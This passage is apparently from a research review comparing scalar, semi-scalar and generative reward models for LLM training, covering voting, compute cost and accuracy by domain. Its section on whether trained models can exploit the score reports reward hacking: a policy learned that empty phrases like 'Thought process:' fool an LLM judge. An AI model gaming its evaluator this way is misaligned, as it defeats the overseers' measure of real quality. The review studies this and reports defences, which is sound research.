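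The evidence for longer reasoning was weaker in a second set of models, which graded the strength of each preference on a six-level scale. Think-RM still beat the best vote by 4.1 points on RewardBench and 3.0 on RM-Bench. On HelpSteer2, however, it scored 76.7%, below the 78.8% for the vote with human explanations. The comparison doesn't include votes over Think-RM's own judgements, so it doesn't show whether combining longer reasoning with repeated sampling would bring further gains.

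A better reward model did not clearly produce a better language model. Hong and colleagues used the reward models in RLHF and measured the trained models' win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a set of general instructions. The model trained using Think-RM had a win rate of 47.2%, compared with 40.3% and 41.1% for those trained using the short models with four votes. After correction for answer length, all three win rates were between 31.6% and 31.9%. Hong and colleagues point out that the reward models were about equally accurate on the dataset that supplied the RLHF prompts, which was probably too easy for deeper reasoning to help.

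### Do long judgements still benefit from votes?

In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that studied judgement distributions, tested voting across repeated runs of a reward model that reasons before its verdict. To get enough reasoning for training, they used about 40,500 examples with explanations to train a separate 14-billion-parameter model to explain why a given preference label is right. This model then wrote explanations for a million labelled pairs that had none. In each of three further rounds, the reward model labelled half a million new pairs by majority vote over several runs, and the separate model explained those labels.

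The separate model wrote several explanations for each pair, and Wang and colleagues chose among them with the score

$$\text{Score} = -\frac{\log p(z \mid s, l)}{\log p(z)}$$

where z is the explanation, s the prompt with its two answers, and l the label. A score closer to zero is better. Suppose a specific explanation has a log-probability of −40 in context and −100 on its own, while a stock phrase has −45 and −50. Their scores are −0.4 and −0.9, so the specific explanation wins, because it makes sense only for this pair.

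Mahan and colleagues found that training on explanations written with knowledge of the label hurt accuracy on unfamiliar tests. Wang and colleagues, who used far more data and filtered out generic text, report the opposite. Their 8-billion-parameter GRAM-R² scored 85.7% on RM-Bench with one judgement, compared with 79.2% for a generative model trained on the same labelled pairs. GRAM-R² also learned from 1.5 million unlabelled pairs, so reasoning may account for only part of the lead.

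Sixteen votes added little to this:

| GRAM-R² | RM-Bench, one judgement | RM-Bench, 16 votes | JudgeBench, one judgement | JudgeBench, 16 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 85.7 | 86.1 | 81.0 | 81.6 |
| 3 billion parameters | 83.8 | 84.6 | 80.3 | 80.8 |

The gains of 0.4 to 0.8 points are about as large as those Yu and colleagues measured for models with a reward head. A text-only verdict and explicit reasoning are therefore not enough to make repeated sampling worthwhile.

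The absolute scores need confirmation. *EnGRICH* reports 64.2% on RM-Bench in its own test of the 3-billion-parameter GRAM-R², almost 20 points lower. For another reasoning model, the 14-billion-parameter RM-R1, it reports 81.1%, close to the 81.5% that Wang and colleagues list. A different prompt format could explain the discrepancy for GRAM-R². The discrepancy casts less doubt on the gain from voting, because the scores with and without voting come from the same set-up.

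Other reasoning reward models differ mainly in how they learn to reason. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes RM-R1 as a model that first imitates good reasoning texts and then learns by reinforcement. Reward Reasoning Models skip the imitation and use an amount of computation that varies with the difficulty of the input. J1 also uses reinforcement learning, and its 8-billion-parameter version scored 73.4% on RM-Bench, similar to Think-RM. On the same benchmark, Wang and colleagues list 83.9% for the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 and 73.1% for a Reward Reasoning Model of the same size. Such a wide gap between two reasoning models suggests that training matters at least as much as whether a model reasons.

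### Learning from agreement between samples

Voting during training can also improve the model, so that it needs fewer votes later. In ConsistRM, the model judges each pair eight times, and each verdict counts as −1 if it favours the first answer and +1 if it favours the second. ConsistRM adds the average of the eight verdicts to the average of the labels the pair received earlier in training, and the sign of the sum becomes the new label. Suppose five verdicts favour the first answer and three the second, for an average of −0.25. If the earlier labels were +1, +1 and −1, with an average of 0.33, the sum is 0.08 and the new label is +1. The earlier labels outweigh the narrow current majority, which keeps one unlucky round from reversing what the model has learned.

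Each verdict earns +1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. A verdict that matches earns another 0.1 if its critique is among those most similar to the rest of the group. Liang and colleagues report these averages over five benchmarks (in %):

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on human labels | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on plain majority votes | 69.5 | 71.7 |
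| ConsistRM | 71.0 | 73.5 |

Without the history of earlier labels, the larger model fell to 70.4%, slightly below its level before training. Surprisingly, labels from the model's own votes beat human ones. Liang and colleagues present ConsistRM as free of human labels, but they used human labels to select the training pairs, removing those that the model judged correctly all eight times.

Liang and colleagues report that the 4-billion-parameter ConsistRM, which is trained for agreement, improved steadily from 1 to 16 votes and eventually matched an 8-billion-parameter model. This is unexpected, because training for agreement should make votes less useful by teaching the model to give the majority's verdict in a single judgement. If five of eight judgements of a pair are wrong, this training can also make an occasional error permanent. The untrained model's gains were erratic, and training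 on human labels gave steady but small gains. The results appear in a chart without exact figures, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement justifies the extra computation.

### Learning from human critiques

Because a pairwise judge can reach the right verdict by luck, reinforcement learning on verdicts alone rewards many bad critiques. *EnGRICH* addresses this with 12,000 pairs that have a human critique, alongside 48,000 that have only a label. From the human critiques, a helper model learns to list the key points that a good critique of a given pair should make. A second helper marks each point as matched (m of them), missing (u) or incorrect (e), and the critique's quality is

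$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique that gets three points right, omits one and misstates one has q = 6/9 ≈ 0.67. Its reward is 1 plus a multiple of q if its verdict is correct, and 0 otherwise. When every sampled judgement of a pair is wrong, the model revises one using the list of key points, without being told the correct verdict. A successful revision adds a correct example to the group for the model to learn from.

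On seven benchmarks, this raised the average of a Qwen3-4B judge from 65.9% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 69.2%, and that of a Gemma3-12B judge from 67.4% to 70.3%. Critiques also improved. GPT-5.5 rated the critique unreliable for 25.8% of the larger judge's correct verdicts without the quality term, compared with 17.1% for the full method. The helpers are used only during training, whereas DeepSeek's meta reward model has to run on every judgement. These results all use greedy decoding, so they don't show whether better critiques would also make votes more useful.

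### What could a semi-scalar model borrow?

All of these methods were developed for models that write their verdict as text, so we can only infer how they would affect a semi-scalar model. Written criteria would be easy to add, but CLoud scores each answer separately and might apply different criteria to the two answers in a pair. The system should therefore write the criteria once per prompt and use them for both answers. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar separation of writing criteria from scoring for DeepSeek-GRM, to save computation.

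Reinforcement on the outcome can also be applied to reward heads and GenRM-CoT. For a reward head, a pair of critiques could receive +1 if the preferred answer gets the higher reward and −1 if it doesn't. For GenRM-CoT, a verification could receive +1 if its probability of "Yes" is above one half for a correct answer or below one half for an incorrect one. This would train the model to favor critiques that lead to correct scores, which CLoud's loss does not do. It might not widen the gap between two rewards, since a gap of 0.01 would receive the same +1 as a gap of 1.

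A meta reward model can help only if the judgements it chooses between lead to different rewards. If eight critiques give an answer rewards between 0.70 and 0.72, dropping half of them barely changes the average. The rebuilt CLoud is roughly in this situation. GenRM-CoT is a better candidate. In the earlier example, six verifications at 0.99 and two at 0.01 averaged 0.745. If that solution is wrong and the meta reward model keeps both rejections and two of the acceptances, the average falls to 0.50, and a correct solution with a score of 0.7 would now rank above it.

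Longer reasoning suits both kinds of semi-scalar model, but it may make the continuous number less informative, because a token's probability tends towards 0 or 1 once the text has reached a conclusion. Hong and colleagues get a graded signal from the length of the reasoning instead. In RLHF, they divide Think-RM's verdict, +1 or −1, by that length, assuming that close comparisons take longer. A verdict after 500 tokens then counts four times as much as one after 2,000.

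ConsistRM's labels would do little for a reward head that gives nearly the same rewards every time. The average would match each single judgement, so training on it would only reinforce the model's existing ranking. *EnGRICH*'s quality score avoids this limitation because it depends on the content of the critique, not on how much the rewards vary. The score would have to be adapted to critiques of single answers instead of comparisons, but it could then teach a CLoud model to find the decisive error. That would make the errors reported in critiques a better basis for adjusting the reward.

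## When is a semi-scalar model still the better choice?

A semi-scalar model is worth using when the developer needs a finely graded score and one written critique corrects errors that a plain scalar model would make. The rebuilt CLoud in the DeepSeek comparison rarely provided both benefits. On most kinds of task, it was more accurate than one of the other two models, the scalar model and DeepSeek-GRM, and less accurate than the other. Critic-RM, whose developers filtered its training critiques, is better evidence for using a semi-scalar model. The choice also depends on cost and on whether the reward will select answers or train a model.

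### What one reward costs

In *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025), Singhi, Bansal and colleagues estimate that a language model with P parameters performs about 2P arithmetic operations for each token it writes. Reading a token takes about as many. For a model with 27 billion parameters, that is about 54 billion operations per token.

The table assumes a 200-token prompt, a 400-token answer and a 400-token critique. It also assumes that the model processes the prompt and answer once and reuses the stored result for every critique. The direct token-probability model processes ten more tokens for the yes-or-no question.

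| Method | Tokens read | Tokens written | Trillion operations | Cost relative to scalar | Sequential steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 600 | 0 | 32 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Direct token probability | 610 | 0 | 33 | 1.0 | 1 |
| One critique and a reward head | 600 | 400 | 54 | 1.7 | about 400 |
| 8 critiques | 600 | 3,200 | 205 | 6.3 | about 400 |
| 32 critiques | 600 | 12,800 | 724 | 22 | about 400 |

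A critique adds only two thirds to the number of operations needed for a scalar reward, but it adds far more to the waiting time, because the model can read 600 tokens at once while it has to write 400 tokens one after another. For each written token, the chip has to load all 54 gigabytes of weights from memory, at two bytes per weight. If the chip performs 300 trillion operations per second and loads two terabytes per second, reading takes about 0.1 seconds and writing the critique about 11 seconds. *RLBFF* (2025) describes a similar gap, with reasoning reward models about two orders of magnitude slower than models that produce one token.

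Eight critiques written in parallel can share each load of the model's weights, so they take little longer than one, as Liu and colleagues also note about DeepSeek-GRM. But the extra critiques still use computing capacity that could have gone to other answers. Sharing also narrows the gap between a scalar model and a single critique when a system judges hundreds of answers together, as in a training run. The number of steps therefore matters most when a user is waiting, and the number of operations when the hardware is fully loaded.

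### Accuracy by domain

The detailed DeepSeek results compare three models built on the same base. CLoud and DeepSeek-GRM combine eight judgements here, and the scalar model is the Bradley–Terry one (accuracy in %):

| Test | Scalar model | CLoud | DeepSeek-GRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Chat | 95.5* | 96.7 | 95.3 |
| RewardBench, Chat-Hard | 86.8* | 85.8 | 80.9 |
| RewardBench, Reasoning | 92.0* | 91.0 | 85.4 |
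| RewardBench, Safety | 52.3* | 56.2 | 89.3 |
| PPE Preference | 68.3 | 67.3 | 64.9 |
| PPE Correctness | 66.7 | 62.4 | 60.3 |
| RMB, helpfulness pairs | 83.0 | 82.1 | 79.5 |
| RMB, harmlessness pairs | 51.0 | 66.1 | 77.1 |

The asterisks mark figures that the original table lists under PairRM, because its two scalar rows appear to be swapped.

CLoud scores between the other two models on every test except Chat, where all three are close. It beats DeepSeek-GRM on hard chat, reasoning and human preferences, but the scalar model does slightly better than CLoud on those tests without generating any text. On safety and harmlessness, the order reverses and DeepSeek-GRM leads by a wide margin. A developer who cares about only one of these domains would therefore have little reason to choose this version of CLoud.

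CLoud's advantage on checkable tasks is also concentrated in programming. With greedy decoding, it scores 62.4% on PPE Correctness and DeepSeek-GRM scores 59.8%, but about two thirds of that gap comes from the programming tasks, where DeepSeek-GRM scores 50.1%, no better than guessing. The two models tie on MATH at 68.8%, and DeepSeek-GRM is 2.1 points ahead on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The scalar model beats CLoud on all five parts of the test, with margins ranging from 0.1 points on the exam questions of MMLU-Pro to 9.8 on programming. Liu and colleagues suggest that scalar models pick up hidden features of answers to reasoning tasks, while a model that judges in writing has to be able to check the reasoning.

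The low Safety scores of both the scalar model and CLoud in the DeepSeek comparison more likely come from the preference data that their scoring models shared than from a general flaw in reward heads. Yu and colleagues' rebuild of CLoud scored 89.0% on Safety with one critique, and Critic-RM scored above 94%. Scalar models trained elsewhere can also be uneven across benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a public scalar model with the same base, scored 94.1% on RewardBench and 56.6% on PPE Correctness.

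Using token probabilities is easier to justify because reading them requires no extra text. When the ordinary judge in the comparison voted with eight judgements, using the probabilities instead of the written choices raised its accuracy by 0.4 points on RewardBench, 0.8 on PPE Preference and 0.6 on PPE Correctness, and left RMB unchanged. These gains are small enough that some may be due to chance, but a developer who already runs such a judge can get them with almost no extra computation.

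### More judgements or more candidates?

In best-of-N selection, the same budget can pay for more judgements of each answer or for more answers. Singhi and colleagues measured this trade-off with verifiers of the GenRM-CoT type. In units of one written solution, the cost of N candidates with k checks each is

$$C = N(1+\lambda k)$$

where λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. Their trained verifiers wrote up to twice as much as the solver, so λ = 2. A budget of 65 then buys 65 unchecked solutions, 13 solutions with two checks each, or five solutions with six checks each.

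The 65 unchecked solutions are useful because the system can return their most common final answer. Singhi and colleagues compared this majority vote with best-of-N using the same amount of computation. The table shows how much more computation the verifier needed to match the vote's best result, and how much more it used for its largest reported gain.

| Model that solves and verifies | Test | To match the vote | For the largest gain | Gain |
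|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained verifier | MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained verifier | MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, untrained verifier | MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, untrained verifier | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained verifier | AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | nearly double |

The MATH sample has only 128 problems, so a gain of 3.8% is about five problems at most. The same Llama verifier looks efficient in the paper's first comparison because it matches the vote with a quarter of the solutions, but that comparison ignores the compute used for checking.

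Verification helped most where the solver was weak. With it, the solver got up to 30% more problems right than with the vote on the hardest level of MATH, and the gain was larger on AIME, a much harder competition. A good verifier can find the right answer even when it is rare among the candidates, which is when a vote fails. An untrained verifier needed up to 16 times as much computation as a trained one to reach the same accuracy.

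Singhi and colleagues fitted the best number of solutions to C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution to C^0.39, where C is the budget. With ten times the budget, one should therefore sample about 3.7 times as many solutions and run about 2.5 times as many checks on each. They also note that counting "Yes" verdicts worked well in place of averaging their probabilities, as expected if the probabilities are close to 0 or 1 after a written check.

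*Fixing the Broken Compass* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested scalar models and process reward models, which score each step of a solution, on mathematics problems. As the number of candidates grew, the reward models more often replaced a correct choice with a wrong one. The wrong solution with the highest reward usually had a final answer that appeared fewer than five times among the samples. Li and colleagues suspect that the reward models' training data contained few such unusual errors.

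This gets worse with N. If 2% of candidates are wrong but get a higher reward than any correct one, at least one of them turns up in 8% of cases with four candidates, 48% with 32 and 99% with 256. If the high reward comes from one careless critique, averaging several critiques can bring it down, so extra judgements become more valuable as N grows. Extra judgements don't help if every critique misses the error. None of the models that Li and colleagues tested writes critiques, so their results don't show which case is more common.

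They also found that best-of-N did worse than a majority vote on easy problems and better on difficult ones. To fix this, they group solutions by final answer and add up the normalised rewards in each group, so that a rare answer can't win because of one inflated score. The complete method, which also changes how the solver generates solutions, raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH from 62% to 67% with a process reward model. Adding up rewards requires numerical scores, which is a practical argument for both scalar and semi-scalar models.

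Neither the vote nor the grouping works for essays or conversations, which have no final answer to count. For these, a scalar model could screen many candidates, and critiques could be written only for the few it scores highest, which would combine both uses of compute with fewer tokens. With the token counts assumed above, scoring 32 candidates once and then writing eight critiques for each of the top four means processing 34,400 tokens, compared with 121,600 if all 32 get eight critiques. The effect on accuracy would need to be tested, because the screening model may discard the best answer.

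### What a continuous reward adds in training

In reinforcement learning, coarse scores can make whole groups of answers useless for training. If all four answers in a GRPO group get a 7, none of them affects the update. A reward head might give the same answers 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69, which GRPO standardises to 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The tiny gaps between CLoud's rewards therefore don't hinder training. But GRPO magnifies these gaps whether they reflect quality or noise, and if they are noise, a tie would be better for training.

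*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well token probabilities work as rewards. The team trained scalar and generative reward models on the same 40,500 preference pairs, and also gave the generative ones human explanations. The token-probability reward is the probability that the judge prefers an answer to the trained model's greedy answer. Their alternative compares each answer with several fixed reference answers, called anchors, and counts the wins. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training with reward models of the same size. AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench test open-ended chat, and the last column is the share of problems solved in a 500-problem MATH sample.

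| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Token probability after reasoning | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Token probability without reasoning | 35.1 | 50.1 | 43.6 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
| Wins against anchors, 8 votes each | 41.3 | 59.8 | 48.6 |

Counting an answer's wins against several anchors trained a better model than using a continuous token probability. Wang and colleagues attribute this to token probabilities collapsing after written reasoning, which leaves them with little information about how much better an answer is. However, the test favours the win count because it draws on several comparisons per answer instead of one. Averaging token probabilities over the same anchors would have been a fairer test, but the main results don't include it.

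Voting made less difference than the switch to anchors, adding 1.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 in the table. When the trained model answered without reasoning first, voting lowered the anchor method's score on that benchmark from 35.2 to 34.8, though it still helped on WildBench and MATH. With eight answers, eight anchors and eight votes, the judge writes 512 judgements per prompt, compared with eight if it judges each answer once.

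Even one critique per answer adds a lot of computation to training. A step with 128 prompts and eight answers per prompt requires the model being trained to generate about 410,000 tokens, at 400 tokens per answer. If critiques are as long as answers, one critique per answer doubles that total, and eight multiply it by nine. Liu and colleagues name low efficiency as the main obstacle to using generative reward models in large-scale online training.

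Running the judge alongside other work can reduce the delay it causes. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives timings for a related case, in which a second process scores critiques while a judge is being trained. For a 7-billion-parameter judge, a training step took 156 seconds without this scoring, 289 seconds when training waited for it, and 196 seconds when the two overlapped. For a 32-billion-parameter judge, overlapped scoring added 17% to the step time.

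*RLBFF* trains a 70-billion-parameter model to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a response satisfies a stated principle. The reward is log p(Yes) − log p(No), the difference between the two logits, so it keeps growing as the probability of "Yes" approaches 1. Raising that probability from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the reward from 4.6 to 6.9. Because a reasoning version was much slower, the developers used this model to compare training data and trained the reasoning version only on the best mix.

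*SHE* (2025), which trains a model to judge the relevance of search results in online shopping, reports a small advantage for written judgements. On 13,000 examples, the macro F1 score (F1 averaged over classes) was 77.04 with the baseline method, 77.31 with a scalar reward model and 77.66 with a generative one. The developers also found scalar scores hard to diagnose because they come without reasons. A critique helps with diagnosis only if it is accurate, and CLoud's printed examples include critiques that endorse a wrong answer even though the reward head gives that answer the lower score.

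### Better judges, worse training

Accuracy on a fixed benchmark is a poor guide to which judge trains the better model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories, using judges that either reasoned first or immediately answered "A" or "B". The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed story pairs at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But in seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered immediately trained the better writer, according to a separate 32-billion-parameter evaluator.

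The training curves suggest that the writers learned to exploit the reasoning judges. With a 4-billion-parameter judge and a writer of the same size, the writer's Elo rating (a score computed from pairwise comparisons) peaked at 803 when the judge reasoned, then fell to 501 by step 460. It peaked at 961 when the judge answered immediately. Raychev and colleagues used one judgement per answer order during training because sampling 5 or 16 reasoned judgements had raised accuracy on the fixed pairs only modestly.

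The judges that answered immediately learned by imitation and the reasoning judges by reinforcement, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference in results. The evaluator also answers immediately and learned by imitation, so it may share preferences with judges of the same kind. A limited check with another evaluator was inconclusive. The judges gave written choices, so the result applies to direct token-probability models only by analogy, but it removes one argument for assuming that a critique is always worth generating in training.

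### Can the trained model exploit the score?

Reinforcement learning searches for answers that get a high reward, including answers that don't deserve it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge compared each answer with a reference answer and replied "YES" or "NO". The model being trained stopped solving problems, and its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. They contained only phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept accepting.

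Zhao and colleagues then tested ten empty responses of this kind, including a single colon and a blank space, on five sets of problems. The Qwen judge accepted them 66.8% of the time on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4%. A judge with a low average can still be exploitable. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as a correct answer to 53.6% of GSM8K problems.

Repeated sampling was not a reliable defence. With written reasoning and a majority vote of five, the Qwen judge's average fell to 50.9%, but its rate on GSM8K rose from 87.6% to 95.5%. The average for a 7-billion-parameter version rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. The test changed reasoning and voting together, so their effects can't be separated. But a vote can't correct an error that most of the judgements share, and training steers the model towards such errors.

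Improving the training data worked much better. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions, labelled "NO", to 160,000 ordinary examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted only 0.1% of the empty responses and still agreed closely with human judgements. Leaving the question out of the prompt also helped in mathematics, where the judge can check the answer against the reference alone.

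These judges gave binary verdicts, and a continuous reward might make the problem worse. Suppose an empty phrase raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.05 to 0.20. A judge that uses greedy decoding still outputs "No", so the reward doesn't change. A token-probability reward quadruples, and GRPO reinforces the phrase. A continuous reward therefore helps a model learn small exploits as well as small improvements. Developers can add empty and truncated answers to the training data of a semi-scalar model just as easily, though Zhao and colleagues did not test this with reward heads or token probabilities.

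### Which model for which task?

A plain scalar model suits scoring large volumes of answers to checkable tasks when no reference answer is available. It had the highest score of the three models on PPE Correctness and takes a single pass. A direct token-probability model takes practically the same compute and is more flexible when the criterion changes from prompt to prompt, as it does in *RLBFF*.

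Text-only judges are the better choice for safety if the semi-scalar alternative resembles CLoud, which scored 33 points below DeepSeek-GRM on RewardBench's Safety category in the DeepSeek comparison. They also suit training on open-ended tasks when the budget allows many comparisons, because counting wins against anchors worked better than both scalar and token-probability rewards in *RRC*.

A critique with a reward head is a good choice for a general-purpose reward model when the developer has preference labels to filter the training critiques. With one critique per answer, Critic-RM scored 4.1 points higher on RewardBench than a scalar model trained on the same data. Another 31 critiques added at most 0.9 points, so a single greedy critique is normally the right starting point.

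GenRM-CoT and similar verifiers are most useful for hard problems with definite answers, where the solver rarely succeeds and a majority vote fails. Sampling several judgements per answer is also easiest to justify on these problems, provided the budget is large and the number of answers grows faster than the number of judgements per answer.
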